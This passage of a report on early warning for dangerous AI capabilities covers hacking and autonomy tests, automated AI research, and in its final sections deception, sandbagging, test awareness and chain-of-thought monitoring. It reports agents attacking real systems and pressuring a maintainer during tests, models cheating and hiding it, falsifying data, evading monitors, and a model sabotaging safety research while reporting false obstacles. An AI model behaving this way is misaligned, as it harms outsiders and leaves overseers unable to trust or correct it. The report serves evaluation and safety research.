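| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy results | 116 days after |

OpenAI's High and Critical tiers were about six months apart, or closer to seven if the September confirmation is the end point. At AISI's February rate of progress, six months is 1.3 doublings, less than the two in the earlier worked example of a safety buffer. Models were by then exceeding that rate, so ability probably grew by more than 1.3 doublings between the tiers.

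The public learned of the results within a day of OpenAI, and the tests had taken only a few days. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long Astra had been able to do these things before the tests began. Governments learned by 7 August at the latest, when OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test the model. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told any of them earlier, and nothing on the public record shows that officials knew before the public did.

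Independent evidence from the range took much longer. AISI's report appeared 89 days after Astra's release. By then OpenAI's paying customers already had the model, though with safeguards that AISI's testers had switched off. Running the tests can't explain most of that delay, because at the median times all 23 completed runs would have taken about four weeks if run one after another, and far less in parallel. Building the range, waiting for the newer model and preparing the report presumably took up the rest. AISI may have shared its findings with OpenAI or other parts of the British government sooner.

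The later evidence helps show whether OpenAI was right to call Astra Critical. In September, the case that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help was strong but open to dispute. Experts had led the most impressive work, and Astra had solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Zero Energy comes closer to meeting OpenAI's alternative condition, a new kind of attack given only a general goal, because the models received a goal and found their own way to it. It still doesn't prove that the condition was met, since the test had no defenders and a faulty starting position.

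If OpenAI had required evidence as good as Zero Energy before strengthening its safeguards, it would have acted almost four months later. Instead it used the 27 days before release to test and improve protections. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. The company's lead time was probably zero or negative, since Astra most likely had the ability already. For people defending their own networks, the more useful deadline is when anyone can download a similar model.

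### How soon open-weight models follow

In July 2026, AISI compared leading open-weight models with older closed ones. The strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was released in June. On AISI's puzzles, it matched the best closed models of February, four months earlier, and on the ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. It considers the result from the ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles. The true lag may be a little shorter, because AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance.

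February was also when OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack. If that model was typical of the best at the time, anyone could download a model with an ability near OpenAI's High level about four months later. A full-length attempt at a range also cost less, at about $46 with GLM-5.2 compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how fast governments can warn about such a model. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before the parameters were due.

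The evaluators found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. By that measure the lag was shorter than AISI's estimate, although Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models. If its true success rate was 10%, a test of ten attempts would have missed this ability 35% of the time.

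The assessment was rough because the way Moonshot hosted the model let the two institutes run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also had no obvious way to stop Moonshot from publishing the model. The warning was useful mainly to defenders, who learned that a model able to attack small, weakly protected networks would soon be beyond anyone's control.

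By the same reasoning, open-weight models will match Astra roughly between January and April 2027 if they follow 4 to 7 months after its September release. Haigh, using a lag of 4 to 6 months, expects comparable open models during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Defenders who started on 7 August would have had about five to eight months to prepare, while those who waited for the Zero Energy report would have one to four. AISI cautions that its measured lag may not apply to jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so open models could take longer to catch up. Haigh advises fixing flaws within hours instead of days, taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

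### How soon evaluators would flag a new hacking ability

These estimates assume a leading developer that tests each model before release, except in the last row, which covers open-weight models. As with weapons, deciding that a danger can't be ruled out counts as flagging it.

| Danger | Time from a testable model to a first flag | Who learns first | Chance of a flag before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
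| Writing attacks for known flaws | 1–3 days | The developer | About 95% |
| Finding and exploiting new flaws in hardened software | 1–2 weeks | The developer and its outside testers | About 85% |
| Taking over a network with no active defenders | 1–3 weeks | The developer or a government institute | About 85% |
| Taking over a network with a capable security team | 3–12 months | Government institutes or the victims | About 35% |
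| An open-weight model catching up with a known danger | 1–4 weeks | Government institutes | About 50% before its parameters are public |

The first three figures are high because the tests are fast and automatic, and because developers already expect each new model to be better at hacking. OpenAI warned about Astra within days, but a developer that tested only finished models, or used a low token limit, could take longer or miss the ability. The estimate for defended networks is much lower because the main public ranges still lack a security team. For open-weight models, the chance depends largely on whether the developer offers the model through its own service first, as Moonshot did. If it publishes the weights on the first day, even a test that takes an afternoon will come too late to affect the release.

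## Autonomous action and automated AI research

The dangers described so far involve someone using a model to do harm. Evaluators test autonomy because a model might also do damage that nobody asked for, or speed up AI development until people can no longer check each new model properly. They look for three abilities: completing long tasks, copying itself and paying for its own upkeep, and doing AI research. A model can have one without the others. For example, an agent that can program for a week may still fail to rent a server if the provider requires a passport.

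### Long tasks

The best-known time horizons come from METR, whose tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and hacking. For most tasks, METR times professionals with an average of about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. METR explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can keep running. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The professionals start each task knowing nothing about the project, like a new contractor, so someone already familiar with it would be quicker.

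A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task could be among those the model always completes, and an evaluator who judged by the average success rate would wrongly think the model unreliable at it.

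The first four figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last comes from METR's November update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
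| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

METR's horizon estimates have wide error bars, with a 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at the rates of the time. METR (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty to the tasks themselves. About 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at a given length. This alone often makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is half of a two-doubling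 safety buffer. The curve METR fits is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tend to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

People also disagree about how well the horizon reflects performance on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually mark them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in practice. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. METR partly agrees. Its follow-up work found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result than when it ran automatic checks. Faisal also reports that no model matched people on the new tasks that call for judgement.

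METR's time horizon is probably a fair guide to what models can do in hacking, where success is easy to check. It probably overstates what they can do in AI research, so a developer that relied on it alone would warn too early.

### Copying itself and acquiring resources

AISI has made the most systematic test of whether a model could spread by itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides this into four parts: obtaining money and computers, getting the model's parameters out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model tested at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the families, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and get parameters out of weakly protected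 systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI's trends report of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

A model would need all four abilities at once, but AISI tests them separately. If a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each part and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all four 13% of the time. Repeated attempts would improve its odds, but a developer that caught the first attempt might not allow a second.

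An agent working inside an AI company has fewer steps to complete, because the computers and the model's parameters are already there. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge. A model could therefore be dangerous inside a company even if it fails RepliBench's identity checks.

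### When a model counts as automating research

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two tests for automated AI research, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. This requires that Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. The earlier rate must be at least as high as the highest rate Anthropic sustained over three or more generations of models without much help from AI.

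Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two years of gains into one, and those gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and better algorithms make that computing three times as effective, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year of doubled progress therefore increases it 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 2 × 9 = 18 times.

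If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Research on algorithms would therefore have to go three times as fast for total progress to go twice as fast. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity might not double progress. One likely reason is that researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

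Google DeepMind has a similar pair of thresholds. Its acceleration level depends on AI having already sped up development. A model reaches the higher automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. DeepMind recommends its strictest security for such a model, because a thief with enough computers could use it to build far more powerful models.

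Companies also watch their own productivity for signs of either threshold. DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own results should show roughly what its models can do. A criminal, by contrast, may put more work into getting a model to help with an attack than the evaluator did in testing it. Developers have strong commercial reasons to get good research out of their models, so weak elicitation is less likely here than in weapons testing.

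A company can measure a speed-up only after it has begun. If the pace of progress doubled overnight, a company that tracks its progress over the past twelve months would measure a speed-up of only 1.25 times after three months, because nine of the twelve months would still be at the old pace. It would measure 1.5 times after six months and 2 times after a full year, by which time it would have built a year's worth of models at the faster pace. A shorter window would show the change sooner, but it would contain so few models that one unusual result could distort the measurement. Anthropic's wording lets the company act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet measured. To do so, the company needs a way to forecast the doubling, and tests of research ability can help.

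### Conflicting results from research tests

Three tests from 2026 gave very different impressions of how good models are at AI research.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model decided what to try and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so if the trend was smooth, they did not catch up with the best experts until around the middle of 2026.

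Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gave models a harder problem, which was to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent one.

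In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. TasteVal covers the middle of a research project, after someone has defined the problem and before anyone has to defend the answer. Epoch required a new idea, and Kirgis and colleagues required a result that specialists would accept. Models may well be excellent at running a research programme and still poor at starting or finishing one. But two questions and one training method are a tiny sample, and the models that failed were a generation older than the one that did best on TasteVal.

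METR has tried to compare the costs of human and AI research using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement and above which the person becomes cheaper than the agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and measured horizons from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI ideas usable in principle, though many were unoriginal.

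The agents had a hard starting point because people had already made training 33 times as fast, and easier gains may remain in areas that fewer people have worked on. A company can also benefit from many small gains. But both of Anthropic's conditions are about large effects, and none of these tests directly measures whether a company is seeing such effects.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR looked for such effects from inside Anthropic during the 11-week investigation for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put Anthropic's progress at about twice the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and relied heavily on an index that Anthropic uses to compare models. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times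 as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. In Anthropic's example, where doubling means an 81-fold gain in a year, 1.9 times as fast means a gain of about 65-fold (9 to the power 1.9).

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would mean that part of the speed-up is not real. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025.

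Anthropic employees using the strongest internal model gave a far higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Some of the gap between 12 and 1.9 would be expected if computing time limits progress, and the rest may be due to poor self-assessment. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge their own productivity. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

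In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report put the best estimate just below two, but described an overall speedup above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator stood at 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already passed "dramatic acceleration".

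Anthropic thus had grounds for doubt by August, but the public learned of them only on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out themselves, because three of the models behind the estimate were unreleased. Zvi notes that the speed-up looks smaller without the latest internal models, at about 1.7. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

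The data are too noisy to show whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1, and Anthropic's threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range. A lower alert threshold would help. Zvi reports that Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published, so an alert set at 1.5 would have gone off by then, without anyone needing to settle the exact figure. Anthropic already says in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but the policy doesn't set any.

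### Warnings nobody had planned

The clearest signs of dangerous autonomy in 2026 came from hacking tests. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models being tested had acted against real systems or people outside the test.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI has also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

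Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

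AISI's *Incident Report* gives the fullest timeline. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, the same day that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

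AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 (3%). If a model takes unauthorised actions in 3% of runs, an evaluator who runs it only ten times has about a three in four chance of seeing none.

These rates can't be applied to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that their targets were real. It found no real-world harm from the misbehaviour and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

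Even so, the incidents revealed a serious gap in autonomy testing. A time horizon shows whether an agent can finish a task, and RepliBench shows whether it can perform the steps of copying itself. Neither was designed to show what an agent will do to outsiders when a task is difficult and an unauthorised route is open. That depends on ability, propensity and access, and all three happened to be present in the hacking tests. By June, METR's study of internal agents had given a general warning about rogue agents' ability and motive, but this did not lead AISI to reconsider its internet access in time. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

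It also matters that the staff scoring AISI's test learned of the problem from general security monitoring. Scoring only whether the agent solved the challenge could have missed how it behaved along the way. AISI is now checking older evaluations for behaviour it may have overlooked, and nobody yet knows when models first began to act this way. It is also tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring.

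OpenAI used the experience to design planned tests. These were the decoys, in which Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should also consider the evidence that models recognise tests. The decoy results are encouraging about one known kind of failure, but a new kind could still appear first in a test of something else.

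### How soon evaluators would flag a new form of autonomy

A warning before public release is early enough for some of these dangers but too late for others, which can begin to cause harm while only the developer's staff are using the model. The estimates below are judgements for a leading developer, and each has its own deadline.

| Danger | Time to a first flag | Who learns first | Deadline | Chance of a flag by then |
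|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing much longer tasks | 1–3 weeks from a testable model | The developer | Public release | About 90% |
| Copying itself and acquiring resources | 2–6 weeks from a testable model | The developer or a government institute | Wide internal use | About 55% |
| Replacing research staff | 1–2 months from a testable model | The developer | Wide internal use | About 50% |
| Doubling the pace of AI progress | 3–9 months from the change of pace | The developer | Three months after the change | About 25% |
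| Acting against outsiders unprompted | Hours to days from the first act | Security staff or the victims | The first act | About 20% |

The estimate is highest for long tasks because the tests are quick and developers expect progress. It is lower for self-copying, mainly because staff may start using a model before anyone has run the full set of tests. Developers will look hard for a model that can replace researchers, but they can confirm that a model can do this only by letting it do real research, which already counts as internal use.

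The figure for doubled progress is based largely on Anthropic's case. The company came close to flagging the change in August, and the public heard about it three months later. The estimate for unprompted action is the lowest because evaluators have only just begun to test for it. Better monitoring could shorten the delay from days to minutes, but it would still detect an act only after it had begun.

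## Deception and hidden ability

A deceptive AI model could mislead its users or sabotage the work they give it. It could also hide any other dangerous capability from the tests meant to detect it. If a model hid its skill at hacking, the evaluator would record a low score, and nobody would be warned, however good the alert threshold and testing schedule were.

### Errors that delay a warning or raise a false one

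A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test, may keep scoring low even after an evaluator raises the token limit and gives the model better tools. A model needs test awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, to hide something only from evaluators. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone.

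Sandbagging delays warnings. If a model can complete 8-hour tasks but performs as if its limit were 2 hours, it hides two doublings of ability. That equals the whole safety buffer in the earlier example, so the alert would go off only after the model had reached the capability threshold.

Cheating mostly causes false alarms. If a model honestly solves 40% of tasks of a certain length and cheats unnoticed on another 10%, the evaluator will record a 50% success rate and overestimate the model's time horizon.

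Test awareness can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate how badly a model would behave outside the test. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may behave worse because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real.

### The thresholds

Google DeepMind tracks a level of stealth and situational awareness that concerns a model's ability to undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. Its example of a safeguard is monitoring the model's written reasoning, which will work least well on a model that is good at stealth.

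In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues describe DeepMind's tests for abilities a model would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Five tests measure whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven measure whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings. If a model fails, DeepMind can argue that it isn't yet capable of scheming, but the argument works only if the model was trying to pass.

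Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these traits must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic thinks this is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety.

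Part of this threshold depends on how people use the model, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. Tests of the model's abilities would not detect this. Anthropic also declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own safety standard here, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Tempting a model to deceive

The most common test gives a model a goal and an obstacle that it can get around by being dishonest. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the results of such tests since 2024. In December 2024, Apollo found that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming. In May 2025, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model it had studied. That September, it found evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a version of Claude Sonnet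 4.5.

Newer models usually deceive less in tests. OpenAI reports that Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. An evaluator who ran the test on Astra only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

AISI's results suggest the opposite. AISI simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In one comparison, such behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when AISI prohibited internet access more explicitly, so unclear instructions probably explain much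 of it.

Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the result is partly a false alarm. But in the testing incidents earlier in the year, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting against outsiders. AISI is running more experiments to test how much the belief matters. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues against reporting a single score from this kind of test on its own, because some errors appear only when a person reads the transcripts.

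### When models recognise the test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. In early 2026 this stopped Apollo from assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first version of the model on 24 January, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, and Anthropic released the model 12 days later. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's explanation that it had seen no egregious misbehaviour, but that the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo could not have learned much without substantial further experiments.

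In May, Apollo Research reported the highest rate of awareness of being tested that it had yet seen, in Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo then had three days to test Astra, which expressed such awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi noted that OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows still more signs of awareness.

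Evaluators can check whether awareness affects a model's behaviour by comparing runs with and without it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but Astra also expressed awareness more often, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but Astra might also have been aware in some runs without saying so, and that could explain it.

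Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic researchers tried to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by suppressing patterns of internal activity that seemed to be linked to spotting fake material. Expressed awareness fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the pattern, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, though the suppression may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

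*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews other experiments, which differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that expressed awareness had little influence on open-weight models' answers, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Work by Schoen and colleagues suggests that awareness reduces covert misbehaviour, so training against scheming may look more successful than it is. The effect probably varies with the model and the test, so evaluators would have to measure it each time.

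All these comparisons have trouble with awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In one experiment covered by the same review, models trained on documents about how safety tests are designed scored as safer without mentioning a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that developers' published figures usually count only the awareness a model expresses in writing. A falling rate could therefore mean that models recognise fewer tests or that they have stopped mentioning the ones they recognise. More realistic tests would help, but models can infer a lot from small details. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Blog*, an agent in one of the Institute's isolated test environments identified AISI by name despite initial countermeasures.

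### AISI's study of cheating

In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Another AI model read each run, including the reasoning where AISI had access to it, and marked any action that broke the rules. All five models tested cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

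| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models about as often, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. The rates are minimums, because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI concluded that a model's training matters as well as its ability.

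Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to write out its reasoning, wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

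So far, cheating by models has mainly slowed evaluators down. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, they haven't missed a successful cheat. Each extra week of checking shortens the lead time by a week. Cheating can also ruin a test, and it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Astra behaves better but is harder to monitor

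Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Astra's chain of thought became less informative at the same time as its behaviour improved.

In a test OpenAI built after it finished training Astra, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence when it misbehaved. When OpenAI told each model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor designed to spot sandbagging missed about nine in ten of Astra's deliberate mistakes and almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

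Monitors that can also see a model's actions are much better at catching sabotage, which leaves traces such as a changed file. They help less with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

AISI measured a related ability, solving mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra's 50% time horizon on these was 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The horizon doubled about three times between the two models, which were released eight weeks apart. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may therefore soon miss more of what it does. Harder tasks still leave evidence, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

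These results show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI has not caught it sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test without being told to. OpenAI treats monitoring as an addition to the model's good behaviour. But the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests that Astra often recognises as tests, and OpenAI detects that recognition partly by reading the same written reasoning that it monitors.

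### Looking inside the model

An evaluator who can't trust a model's words may be able to learn more from its internal activity. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two teams of researchers. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify the underperforming ones without knowing how the models had been made. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, according to Jordan and Joseph's *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*.

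AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compares the ten methods the second team tried. Reading transcripts and asking the models to confess both failed. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, worked fairly well at first, but the other team found ways to trigger false positives.

Further training worked best. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test, it recovered its full performance every time. The same training also improved the honest models, so an improvement couldn't show which models had been sandbagging. This limitation matters less for early warning, because an evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. But the method requires a correct solution to train on, which evaluators often lack for open-ended work, and outside evaluators rarely have permission to train a developer's model. Apollo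 Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for letting outside evaluators see more of a model's internals.

Sandbagging may also have been harder to detect in the game than it would be in practice. The game's models had been trained to underperform automatically, whereas a model that chose to underperform would probably have to reason about when to do so and might give itself away. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI searched its past test runs and found no overt sandbagging, though it did find some test awareness and some indirect refusals.

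### The closest real case

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research and not disclosing it. Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly with a different model, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

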